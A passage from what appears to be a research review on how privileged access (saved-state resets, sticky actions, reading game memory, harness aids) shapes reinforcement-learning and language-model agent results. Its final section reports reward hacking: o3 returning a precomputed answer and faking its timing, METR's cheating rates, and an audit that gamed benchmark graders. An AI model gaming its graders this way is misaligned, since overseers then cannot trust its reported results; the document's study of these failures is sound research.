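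In 18 of the 20 runs the team examined, the agent had touched the object at least ten times as often as it had grasped it. Ecoffet and colleagues interpret this as derailment, meaning that the agent discovered how to grasp the object but could not reliably do it again. Reloading solves that problem completely because the simulator restores a state in which the object is already in the gripper. But the comparison agent lacked an archive as well as reloading, and the team did not try the policy-based version on the robot, so the experiment shows only the combined value of remembering and reloading.

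### Without game knowledge

The policy-based version always used cells built with game knowledge, so its results also don't show how well it would perform without that knowledge. An agent that has to play its way back to a cell may depend on game knowledge even more than one that reloads a saved state, because a badly chosen cell can be impossible to reach.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022) provide some evidence in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, which removes both the save function and the game knowledge. Their program, Latent Go-Explore, replaces cells with a neural network that learns to summarise each screen as a short list of numbers. The program is more likely to return to screens whose summaries have few close neighbours. It reaches them by playing through a shortened version of the route that led there before.

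Gallouédec and Dellandréa compared Latent Go-Explore with policy-based Go-Explore using the shrunken-screen cells. They gave the programs no rewards and counted how many cells each one visited. Latent Go-Explore did slightly better on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, with three runs per game. But both programs found far fewer cells than the roughly 5,000 that Go-Explore had found on Montezuma's Revenge with game knowledge and reloading. The researchers conclude that game knowledge and reloading are critical for exploring such games.

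The conclusion is reasonable for the two settings together, but the comparison changes both at once, so it cannot show which matters more. It also uses a different learning algorithm from the original policy-based version. Still, the result suggests that the score of 97,728 points is a poor guide to what an agent could do without either advantage.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa also point out that returning to a state by playing changes which routes are useful. Near the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can get to the bottom of the left-hand ladder by jumping from a ledge, which is shorter but fatal, or by going the long way round. An agent that always follows the shortest recorded route will therefore probably never reach the first key, so Latent Go-Explore does not automatically replace a long route with a shorter one.

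The program also has to start every episode in the same state. If a game generates a new level each time, the place the program needs to return to may not exist. A saved state contains the level as it was, so a program that reloads it doesn't have this problem during its search.

### Access in theory

Theorists treat the kind of access a learner has as part of the definition of the problem. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning with very few assumptions, devotes separate chapters to different kinds. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, define the main ones:

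- **Online access:** the learner chooses a policy and observes an episode from the normal start.
- **Local simulator:** the learner can also start from any state it has already encountered.
- **Generative model:** the learner can ask what any action would do in any state, including states it has never reached.
- **Reset distribution:** the learner can start from states drawn at random from a supplied collection.

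Go-Explore's search has a local simulator, while Salimans and Chen's method is closer to having a reset distribution. Some learners have a local simulator automatically. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) gives the example of a language model writing text, where the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A researcher can return to an earlier state just by feeding the text up to that point back in.

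The guarantee that Mhammedi and colleagues proved for learning with resets comes with a formula. Their algorithm, SimGolf, starts with a set Q of candidate value functions, which estimate how many points each action will eventually lead to. One of them must be correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, SimGolf finds a policy within ε of the best possible average score, using a number of episodes on the order of

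H⁵ C² log(|Q|/δ) / ε⁴,

ignoring some smaller logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode. C, the coverability, measures how widely different policies can scatter across the environment. It is small if there is some fixed spread of states and actions that no policy departs from too much. More precisely, no policy reaches any state and action more than C times as often as they occur in that spread.

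The formula contains no exponential. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 32 if the other quantities stay the same, whereas in the chain, doubling the length from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the number of random episodes by more than a million.

SimGolf needs few episodes but too much computation to be practical, so the paper introduces a second algorithm that is practical to compute but requires stronger assumptions. The paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that learning without resets is impossible under the same conditions.

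Later work shows that resets are much less useful to a learner that lacks value functions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider a learner that has only a set of candidate policies and must find the best one. They prove that a local simulator does not make this manageable in general, even if the set includes the best possible policy. Unlike a value function, a set of policies gives the learner no way to judge whether a state is promising before the episode ends.

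A reset distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Li (2026) proves this in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets*, using a game that resembles the chain with hidden mistakes. Each step has two actions, and the sequence of correct actions is secret. Every screen is effectively new, so the learner cannot tell whether it has made a mistake, and rewards come only at the end.

Suppose the game has 100 steps. Starting from the beginning, the learner earns something only if its first 50 actions are all correct, which random play achieves about once in 10^15 attempts. The learner can also start partway through, from a collection of states that covers the game well. If it starts in the second half, it earns half a point or nothing equally often, whatever it does. If it starts in the first half, the rewards contain a clue, but only when it gets every later action right, including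 those in the second half. It can't learn the second half first, as the backward algorithm requires, because starting there reveals nothing.

Li also shows that a stronger condition on the starting states makes the task easier, but the number of episodes still grows exponentially with the square root of the game's length. The condition limits the ratio between the probability that an action leads to a given state and the probability that the collection supplies that state.

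Krishnamurthy and colleagues do find a case where learning from policies becomes manageable. The learner needs both a local simulator and a reset distribution that meets this stronger condition, and the environment must have a small number of underlying situations, each of which can produce many different screens. Their algorithm uses the resets to build a small model of the game, then compares the candidate policies in that model without having to learn about every screen separately. Go-Explore's cells have a similar purpose, but its designers had to decide in advance how to group the screens.

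## Whether results survive once the access is withdrawn

A policy trained with privileged access still plays well without that access if it learned to respond to what is on the screen, but not if it only stored button presses that work in one exact version of the game. Researchers usually test for this by adding randomness, which disrupts memorised timing but should do little harm to a policy that responds to the screen.

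### A program that only memorises

The Brute, the algorithm that Machado and colleagues used to exploit deterministic Atari games, learns nothing general about how to play. It identifies each moment by the full sequence of actions and screens since the start of the game. If two different sequences of actions lead to the same screen, the Brute treats the results as unrelated situations.

The program works backwards from the ends of its tree of histories and gives each node the value of the best continuation it has found. If jumping earned 100 points and then nothing, while waiting earned nothing at first but led to 300, the program will wait next time. In a deterministic game, each value is a score the program can earn again, though a continuation it hasn't tried might score higher.

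Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, scored differently, in which the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

### How sticky actions expose it

Sticky actions interfere with the timing of the player's moves. Suppose the agent chooses action a at time t, and the emulator executed action A₍ₜ₋₁₎ on the previous frame. The emulator now executes

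Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς,

Aₜ = A₍ₜ₋₁₎ with probability ς,

where ς, the stickiness, is normally 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the probability that the emulator repeats the old one exactly k times first is

ςᵏ(1 − ς).

The new action therefore takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than six milliseconds. The 2017 paper swaps ς and 1 − ς in the formula, printing it as (1 − ς)ᵏς. That would make an immediate response only 25% likely, which contradicts the paper's own definition.

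Most Atari agents choose an action every fourth frame. For these agents, the previous action lasts through all four frames in only one of every 256 choices, on average.

Machado and colleagues use Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off the edge, to explain why they preferred sticky actions to other kinds of randomness. If the environment delayed every action by a random time, an agent that had chosen to jump towards the edge could not cancel the jump before the delay ended. With sticky actions, the agent can switch to "do nothing" before it lands, and the switch will probably take effect in time. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would be harsher, because one wrong jump can be fatal.

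The researchers trained three programs for 50 million frames on each of five games, first without sticky actions and then with them. The programs were the Brute, DQN, and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, a simpler learning method that relies on hand-designed features of the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 games played in training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), deterministic | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
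|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, the two games on which it had beaten the learning methods. DQN lost 11% on Asterix and changed by 3% or less on the other four games. The Brute's scores probably fell because the same long history almost never recurs once the timing varies. Most branches of its tree then record only one attempt, so the branch that looks best may owe its score to luck.

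Sarsa(λ) fared worse than DQN, losing 18% on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders, so a program that doesn't memorise can still lose points. Later work found larger effects on ordinary learning methods. In *Dopamine*, a paper describing Google Brain's research software, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) ran DQN and three of its successors with their published settings and again with a standard set that included sticky actions. Scores on Space Invaders and Seaquest differed so much that the two sets of graphs needed different scales, and the researchers attributed most of the difference to sticky actions. The leading agent on Seaquest also changed, from C51, which led by a wide margin under the published settings, to IQN under the standard set.

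Castro and colleagues also changed other settings, such as whether losing a life ended a training episode, so sticky actions may not explain the new ranking. But their results still give reason not to treat every drop under sticky actions as proof of memorisation, because some of it may come from the game becoming harder to control.

### Learning with randomness and being tested with it

Machado and colleagues' experiment used sticky actions during both training and scoring. The Brute's collapse therefore shows that it can't learn in a game with randomness. The experiment did not test whether a solution found in a deterministic game still works once randomness is added.

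An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to that question. It compared two versions of neural networks trained by simulated evolution, one that memorised and one trained with random disturbances. Across 61 Atari games, the memorising version scored higher when nothing was random, but did significantly worse under several kinds of mild randomness, including no-op starts, occasional random actions and repeated actions.

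### Why no-op starts miss memorisation

No-op starts produce at most 31 versions of a game, one for each number of do-nothing actions from 0 to 30. A program with enough practice can memorise a separate list of actions for each version.

The Brute handles this well because its histories include the screens. Once a moving hazard shows which version the Brute is playing, it can follow that version's branch. Learning 31 versions might take up to 31 times as much practice, but everything it learns remains exact. With sticky actions, a route with 50 changes of action can unfold in more than 10¹⁵ ways, even if each change is only on time or late, which is too many for any program to store.

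In their 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues likewise called memorising with no-op starts "more difficult, but still possible".

Starting each test from a position in a human game has the same weakness. The agent faces a less familiar situation, but the game is still deterministic from then on. In Q*bert, an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed series of moves, and neither kind of random start would prevent this.

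### What the harder test showed about Go-Explore

When Go-Explore's November 2018 networks were tested with sticky actions instead of no-op starts, their average score with game knowledge fell from 469,209 to 72,543.

A long game exaggerates small changes in reliability, so a loss of 85% need not mean that the networks had forgotten most of what they knew. According to Lehman and colleagues, the networks finished 29 levels on average in the original test. If a game ended the first time the player failed a level, and the chance of finishing each level were p, the player would finish p/(1 − p) levels on average. An average of 29 would then require a p of about 97%. If points are proportional to levels, the lower score corresponds to about 4.5 levels, or a p of about 82%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real game gives the player several lives and the test had a time limit.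 They suggest that the networks became much less reliable but kept most of their ability to play.

The networks that trained with sticky actions did better. In the January 2019 tests without game knowledge, Ecoffet and colleagues found that the five policies finished level 1 in 99.8% of games, and one of them also finished level 2 every time. A memorised list of button presses could not do this with sticky actions on, so these policies had learned to respond to the screen, at least in rooms they had trained on.

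Testing a finished policy can't show how the program found it. Two laboratories could in principle produce identical networks, one by reloading saved states and the other by playing every game from the start. The networks would get the same result on every test, even though one laboratory's algorithm could learn in environments where the other's could not. Testing also can't show how much practice the policy took or whether the program would have discovered the route in a random game.

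Answering those questions requires randomness during learning, as in the experiment with the Brute. The policy-based version of Go-Explore met this stricter condition because it learned with sticky actions on and never reloaded a state. In preliminary experiments, Ecoffet and colleagues found that turning off sticky actions made its task much easier.

### Routes that did not become policies

Robustification can fail even when the search has found an excellent route. On level 1 of Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues succeeded in 40% of robustification attempts when they used a single route, and in all five attempts when they used ten.

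The improvement may have come from having ten chances to succeed, without any one route becoming easier to learn. The team counted an attempt as successful once the network could match at least one of its demonstrations from close to the start of the game. If each route had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one of the ten would work 99.4% of the time, which is enough to explain five successes out of five. A single network trained on all ten, however, so the chances were not independent and the routes may also have helped one another. Either way, using several routes protects against picking one that is hard to reproduce.

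On Pitfall, all five attempts with full-length routes failed. Each used a single route lasting 18,000 training frames, or 20 minutes of play. The successful attempts used routes half as long but also trained on four at a time, so the comparison can't show whether the shorter length or the greater number of routes made the difference. Even at the 40% success rate from Montezuma's Revenge, five failures in a row would happen about 8% of the time. The team said that training on several full-length routes might have worked better, but that it had lacked the time to try.

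Pitfall's near-identical rooms may also have made the full routes hard to learn. One route crosses one room from right to left and another from left to right, and both rooms contain a blue pool, a swinging vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion. The score and the clock are probably the best clues to which room is which, but they are small and change constantly. The search could tell the rooms apart because its cells included the room number, but the network saw only the screen.

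The training method also needed changes specific to Pitfall. It normally ended an attempt if its score fell below the demonstration's score from 50 steps earlier. Pitfall deducts points for many mishaps, so an attempt that copied the demonstration exactly could lose the same points and be cut off. The team fixed this by letting attempts fall up to 250 points behind.

Ecoffet and colleagues later overcame this failure. The policies in their 2021 paper averaged 102,571 points on Pitfall with game knowledge, close to the maximum of 112,000. The team had by then made several changes, including training on ten routes at once and having the network learn directly from recordings of those routes, so it is unclear which mattered most.

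In the same paper, the team also converted routes into policies on eleven difficult games without using game knowledge. On seven of them, the policies scored higher on average than the searches that supplied their routes, even though only the policies faced sticky actions. The scores on Freeway were equal. On the other three games the policies scored lower, with 57% of the search's score on Gravitar, 74% on Venture and 97% on Solaris.

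The search found routes with superhuman scores on the remaining 44 Atari games. The team did not convert these into policies, because other algorithms could already play the games adequately and the training would have been too expensive. On Frostbite, the search averaged 999,990 points, about a hundred times the previous record. It reached that score with a list of actions in a deterministic game, and nobody has shown that a policy could come close to it with sticky actions.

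### Routes that depend on luck

Ecoffet and colleagues describe a "busy-highway problem", in which a search that saves its progress replaces a robot's safe route over a bridge with a lucky dash through traffic.

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested giving the robustification phase more of the routes from the search, or all of them, so that it could learn to use the bridge if it failed to learn the direct crossing. This works only if the program has kept a route over the bridge. The archive stores only one route to each cell, so the program would have to save the routes it normally discards, or run several searches, some of which might use the bridge. The team also acknowledged that if most of the recorded experience depended on luck, learning from it could be slower than starting from scratch. They did not know how common such problems are.

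Robustification would probably expose a crossing that almost never succeeds, because training would stall there. A moderately dangerous crossing could get through, because the training method requires the network to match the demonstration in only 10% of attempts, and a crossing that succeeds one time in eight would satisfy that. The finished policy might then die on most of its runs. Testing it over many random games would reveal the danger, but not that there was a bridge.

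Poker, which one reader raised as an objection in 2018, is worse for this method because no sequence of actions reliably gives a player two aces, as Ecoffet and colleagues note in their 2019 paper. In a game that deals each player two cards, the chance is one in 221. A search could save a state in which the player holds two aces and explore from it any number of times, but the finished policy would get that hand only once in 221 deals on average, and to play well it would also need to know how to play the other hands.

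### The robot and the shelves

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested whether robustification works outside video games, using the simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves. Proximal Policy Optimization without an exploration bonus never found a reward in five runs per shelf of a billion frames each. The comparison agent with an exploration bonus had also found no reward after two billion frames.

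In the successful routes that Go-Explore's search found, the robot sometimes placed the object gently on the shelf and sometimes threw it in. Each training run used the shortest successful route and nine others chosen to differ from it and from each other as much as possible. To keep lucky throws from counting as successes, the team had the robot continue for up to 54 steps (a little over four seconds) after the object reached the shelf, and penalised it if the object came out again.

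The paper's reported 99% success rate is the share of training runs that succeeded, 198 out of 200. One caption gives it as 99% of trials, but these trials are training runs, not attempts by a trained robot. A run counted as successful if the policy kept its success rate above 98.5% for 150 rounds of training. Two runs had not met this criterion after three billion frames, while the others all met it in fewer than two billion.

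This is strong evidence that the policies no longer needed saved states. The Atari networks saw only the screen, but the robot's network still had another kind of privileged access. The simulator gave it the exact positions and velocities of the object, the doors and the latches, along with which things were touching. A real robot would have to estimate these from cameras and other sensors.

Yin and colleagues' camera-based OmniReset policy succeeded in most attempts at inserting a peg on a physical robot, where nobody could reload a saved state, so a skill learned through resets can survive without them. However, the policy rarely inserted a drawer on the physical robot, although it did so in most simulated attempts.

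## Reading the game's memory

Go-Explore's simulated robot arm could put an object on a shelf without reloading a saved state, but the network controlling it still read the exact positions of the object, doors and latches from the simulator. Resets give a program more practice where it needs it, while memory reading gives it information, so removing one doesn't remove the other.

Reading the game's memory can help a program by revealing information that isn't shown on the screen, such as how long it will be before an enemy reappears. It also provides the visible information as a few numbers, so the program doesn't have to learn to recognise objects in a picture.

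It also matters who reads the memory. A designer may use it to calculate rewards or define cells, a learner may use it only during training, and an agent may need it for every move in the final test. The Arcade Learning Environment calculates rewards from the score in the console's memory, so even Atari agents that see only the screen depend on a designer's access. This is generally accepted because a human player can see the score too.

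### Learning from 128 bytes

Reading an Atari game's memory has not always been an advantage. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the learning agent that read the console's RAM did significantly better than the strongest screen-based agent on 20 games and significantly worse on 29. It beat one of the two weakest screen-based agents on 41 games and lost on 9, and it beat the other on 36 and lost on 15.

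Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, repeated the comparison with neural networks. They used the learning method of the original DQN agent but replaced the screen with the 128 bytes of RAM. They tried a smaller network with two hidden layers, a larger one with four, and two mixed networks that received both the memory and the screen. The table shows the average score from each network's best test period. For the mixed networks, it includes only the better of the two for each game.

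| Game | Screen only | Memory only, smaller network | Memory only, larger network | Screen and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 213 | 100 | 178 | 144 |
| Seaquest | 1,808 | 1,360 | 2,680 | 1,700 |
| Bowling | 54 | 58 | 66 | Not reported |

The larger memory network scored higher on Seaquest and Bowling and lower on Breakout. These comparisons are rough because scores varied widely between test periods, and picking the best period favors lucky results. When the researchers retested their Breakout networks with new random seeds, all the scores fell by about 30%.

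The most surprising result is that the mixed networks scored lower than the screen-only network on both games, even though they received the game's memory as well as the screen. Extra information is only useful if the network learns what it means, and raw memory is hard to interpret. Sygnowski and Michalewski noted that their agents had not learned about features such as the submarine's oxygen supply in Seaquest, although the game stores it in memory.

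Some objects, such as enemy shots in Space Invaders, appear on the screen only on alternate frames, so the screen-based network trained on all four frames between its decisions. Reading the game's memory solved this problem. The memory networks used only the last of the four frames, and the researchers knew of no critical information that this left out.

### Labelling the bytes

Later tools made the memory easier to use by labelling what each byte means. For *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019), Anand, Racah and colleagues used annotated versions of the games' code to label 308 variables across 22 games. Montezuma's Revenge has 15 of them, including the room number.

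"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" used labels read from the game's memory to grade programs that learn to summarise a screen. It froze each program after training and tested whether a simple classifier could work out each variable from the summary alone. On Breakout, always guessing the most common value scored 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an untrained network scored 0.51. The paper's own method, which learns by distinguishing consecutive frames from unrelated ones, scored 0.88, and a network trained directly on the labels scored 0.94. The evaluator reads the game's memory but the program being graded does not, so the access gives the program no advantage.

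In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) went further and turned the memory into a list of objects with positions and sizes. This can require combining several values. In Kangaroo, for example, one of the values that determine the player's position represents height as a category. The researchers tracked objects on the screen during play and looked for bytes that changed with them. They also altered individual bytes to see how the picture changed.

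OCAtari can find objects from either the screen or the game's memory. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster on average, and it can track objects that blink or pass behind others, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on eight games using only the object positions read from memory for the last two frames. These agents did at least as well as agents trained on pixels.

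That result combines both advantages of memory reading, because the agents did not have to recognise objects and could also receive objects that were not currently on the screen. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a set of rewritten Atari games that run on graphics processors, separates the two more clearly. Its object-based input lists only what is on the screen and leaves out internal variables such as the counters that control when objects reappear.

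Learning from objects instead of pixels saves a lot of computing time, even when the object data includes nothing hidden from the screen. JAXtari agents finish 100 million training steps in just under an hour with pixels and in under 17 minutes with objects. Part of the saving comes from not drawing the screen. These times don't show that agents need fewer training steps when they learn from objects.

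An agent trained on perfect object positions may also perform worse when it has to find the objects itself. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that, for agents trained with OCAtari, a learned vision system can replace the memory-based method at test time, but that performance drops.

### How Go-Explore located the player

The version of Go-Explore with game knowledge used the player's position and room to define its cells. Both are in the console's memory, but Ecoffet and colleagues took them from the screen instead.

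One reason for working from pixels was that it is closer to how a program would have to tackle a real environment, and it guaranteed that the search would not benefit from information that isn't shown on the screen. It also avoided a practical problem. When the player enters a new room in Montezuma's Revenge, the screen goes black for a few frames, during which the game updates the room number and the player's coordinates at different moments. A program that reads the memory during those frames may combine the new room with the old position, and could record a cell that the player has never visited.

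In both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the player's character contains pixels with a red value of 228, and nothing else on the screen does. To find the player, the program only had to search for that value.

Tracking rooms took more work. When the player jumped from the far right of the screen to the far left, the program recorded a move to the next room to the right. In Montezuma's Revenge, losing a life can cause a similar jump, because the player reappears where they entered the room. To avoid mistaking this for a room change, the team ended exploration whenever the player lost a life. The program tracked levels by counting exits from treasure rooms, and keys by searching for their shape in the part of the screen that shows what the player is carrying.

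Pitfall required different rules. Its underground passages move the player three rooms at a time, and the last room connects back to the first. A lost life always returns the player to a fixed point on the left, which the program could not mistake for a change of room, so the team let exploration continue after a death. The search could therefore skip every hazard in a room by entering from the right and dying right away, since the player would reappear on the left.

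In the robot experiment, Ecoffet and colleagues did define cells from the simulator's internal state. A cell recorded which half-metre cube the gripper was in, whether it was touching or grasping the object, and whether the object was on the target shelf. For shelves with doors, it also included the positions of the door and latch, using the formula

group = ⌊(d + 0.195) / 0.2⌋,

where d is the distance in metres from the starting position and the brackets mean rounding down. A door that has moved only 5 millimetres is already in a new group, and after that the group changes every 20 centimetres. The search therefore records the first slight opening of a door as a discovery worth returning to.

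The team noted that other researchers had extracted similar information from camera footage of real robots. A camera-based version would still have to detect that first slight movement reliably, which the simulator does perfectly. The comparison agent in this experiment used the same cells, so access to this information does not explain why Go-Explore beat it.

### Whether the hand-coded features mattered more

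Some of Go-Explore's critics in 2018 thought the hand-coded features were a bigger problem than the resets. One said that extracting them had more or less turned Montezuma's Revenge into a grid world, a simple test in which an agent moves between squares on a board. Another called "domain knowledge" a euphemism for hand-crafted features and said they might be the biggest problem with the work.

Anyone watching the screen can see where the player is and which keys they hold, so these features are not privileged access. But people still helped by deciding which facts mattered and writing the code to extract them. The finished network had to play from pixels alone, so only the search used the features directly.

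The 2021 results from Ecoffet and colleagues make it possible to compare this help with the benefit of reloading saved states. All scores below come from tests with sticky actions.

| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 11,618 | 0 |
| Reloading, without hand-coded features | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Reloading, with hand-coded features | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| No reloading, with hand-coded features | 97,728 | 20,093 |

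Removing the features from the version with both advantages cuts its score by a factor of 40 on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 on Pitfall. Removing reloading instead cuts it by factors of 18 and 5, respectively. The critics were therefore probably right that the features contributed more than reloading to the highest scores.

The Pitfall figures are better evidence than those for Montezuma's Revenge, where a policy can keep scoring on near-copies of the third level. On Pitfall, the version with features searched for one billion frames before the team chose its demonstrations, instead of two billion, but it had 15 billion frames of robustification instead of 10 billion. The version without reloading differed in several other ways, so none of these ratios isolates a single cause.

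In November 2018, the version without hand-coded features already scored about three times the previous record on Montezuma's Revenge, contrary to one critic's claim that only the versions with those features significantly improved on earlier records. The criticism was fairer for Pitfall, where Joost Huizinga acknowledged at the time that the shrunken screen did not work well. The later version, which adjusted the shrunken screen automatically, scored slightly above the average human score of 6,463 on Pitfall.

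### Access that ends with training

Researchers often give a learner hidden information during training and then withhold it from the agent they test. Yin and colleagues' OmniReset did this in a common way, by training a student policy that receives only camera images to imitate a teacher policy that receives the simulator's exact state.

Researchers can also give the full state only to the learner's value function, which estimates future points. Better estimates make it easier to tell whether an action helped or the agent was lucky. The finished agent doesn't need the value function to choose its actions, so the researchers can discard it along with its access to the hidden state.

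*Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) applies a related idea to Atari. The researchers recorded the console's memory before and after each action and trained a network to predict every bit of the new memory state. They then used what that network had learned to help train a second one to interpret the screen. The second network takes pixels, not memory, as its input.

A teacher that knows too much can teach badly, though. Suppose a reward is behind one of two identical doors, and a small window shows which one. A teacher that reads the simulator's state walks straight to the correct door, so it never shows the student that it should look through the window first. The student sees the same two doors in every game but watches the teacher choose left half the time and right the other half, so if it copies the teacher, it will succeed only 50% of the time. A student that keeps learning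 from its own rewards may eventually discover the window.

Testing the student without the hidden information reveals such a failure, which is one reason privileged information is easier to accept during training than during the test. A fair comparison of how quickly algorithms learn still has to mention its use, because the other algorithms may have learned without it.

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, received the state of the game as data through a programming interface instead of interpreting pixels. Its results are therefore evidence of how well it chose actions, not of how well it could read a screen. In 2018, one commenter defended Go-Explore by comparing reloading with this use of an interface, and argued that both shortcuts were acceptable if a network could learn to do without them. But the finished Go-Explore network no longer used reloading when it was tested,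 while OpenAI Five depended on the interface throughout its matches.

### Language models playing Pokémon

The same question also arises with language models that play Pokémon, where the harness determines what the model sees. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its model of that name, describes the harness for the agent Gemini Plays Pokémon. The harness reads selected information from the game's RAM and gives it to the model, partly overlaid on a screenshot. This information is meant to be enough to play the game.

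The harness also gives the model a memory. It records the coordinates of each explored square on a map and counts visits to it, much as Go-Explore counts visits to its cells. It has the model summarise its actions every 100 turns and compresses the older summaries every 1,000 turns. For the boulder puzzles near the end of Pokémon Blue, a separate tool prompts Gemini to find a solution by reasoning through the moves, without trying them in a copy of the game.

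Switching to a different Gemini model while keeping the harness unchanged strongly affected performance. This is a fair way to compare the models because they all receive the same help, but it does not show how well any of them would play from the screen alone.

*Orak* (2025), the benchmark behind the 2025 Orak Game Agent Challenge, includes a small test of how much screenshots add to a text description of the game. On Pokémon Red, GPT-4o averaged 38.9 with text alone and 41.7 with text and a screenshot, a difference well within the normal variation for three trials per condition. Gemini scored 83.3 in both conditions. A model that already has a good text description may therefore gain little from seeing the game, but the comparison does not test whether it could play from screenshots alone.

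Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5, which qingze quotes in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, says that the model finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even when their harnesses gave them additional tools.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast several models play Pokémon using the same harness. The models choose their actions from screenshots, and the benchmark counts the frames they take to earn the first gym badge. Claude Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames, against roughly 283,000 for GPT-5.6-sol and 477,000 for Grok 4.6. Kimi K3 got stuck much earlier. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes of play, so the best model took about four times as long. The comparison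 is demanding because the record holder is an expert who has practised finishing as fast as possible.

The benchmark also has a setting in which the models do not need to see the screen. A model edits a complete list of button presses, and the software replays it from the start and reports whether the run reached the goal and how many frames it took, or how far it got if it failed. Fujinuma and colleagues gave the models Opus 5's run as a starting point and allowed 200 rounds of editing. Every model finished at around 395% of the human record, almost exactly where it had started. The game was deterministic and the models could replay it many times, but they received very little information about what happened in each attempt.

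A model can use information that isn't on the screen even when its harness reads nothing from the game's memory. qingze repeated the vision-only FireRed run, read the model's reasoning and found facts in it that were nowhere on the screen. The model had probably learned them from the many Pokémon guides and discussions in its training data. An experienced human player also remembers such facts, so using them isn't privileged access, but it makes the run weaker evidence that the model could find its way through an unfamiliar game.

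Fujinuma and colleagues partly address this by including Tuxemon, an open-source game similar to Pokémon that probably appears much less often in training data. If a model played Pokémon well but Tuxemon badly with the same harness, facts about Pokémon learned in training would be a likely explanation.

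## Language-model agents that reach their own grading state

A language model that plays Pokémon through a harness can do little except press the game's buttons. A coding agent's harness gives it a command line, so it can search files, install software and run programs it has written, sometimes on the machine that will later score its work. Grading state is anything that determines that score, such as the tests, reference answers, scoring code or stored results.

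### How a grader scores an agent

SWE-bench, a widely cited coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that open-source developers have already fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, the agent receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem. It works inside a container and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. A grader then applies the patch and checks whether the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and whether the tests that already passed still do.

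The developers' own fix is usually on the public web, and a copy may be inside the container. The tests may be stored alongside the code. Some graders also run in the environment where the agent has been working. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, scores the agent's work in place, whereas SWE-bench copies the patch into a separate container (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*).

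*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of ten popular benchmarks that found exploitable flaws in all of them. The audit used BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring points without doing the tasks. BenchJack had to run each benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a tested model. It reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

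On six of the benchmarks, the main flaw was that the agent and the grader were poorly separated, or that the grader relied on results the agent could alter. On two others, the agent could access answers, and on the remaining two, the grader ran material the agent had supplied. The total of 219 flaws is less informative than these main flaws because many of the 219 affected only one task, while a single design flaw could expose every task in a benchmark.

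The audit measures whether shortcuts are available, not how often models take them. Its designers told BenchJack to look for shortcuts, but a model trying to fix a bug may never notice them. The rate at which models take such shortcuts varies widely between studies.

### Reading the answer

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring system had already computed the correct answer, and o3's program found and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

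In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated at some point in every run.

METR suspects that access explains part of the difference. The model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different harness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. Wang and colleagues cite METR as finding cheating in more than 30% of runs by o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had not measured how the rate varied across models, and its figures support 30% only for o3 on RE-Bench.

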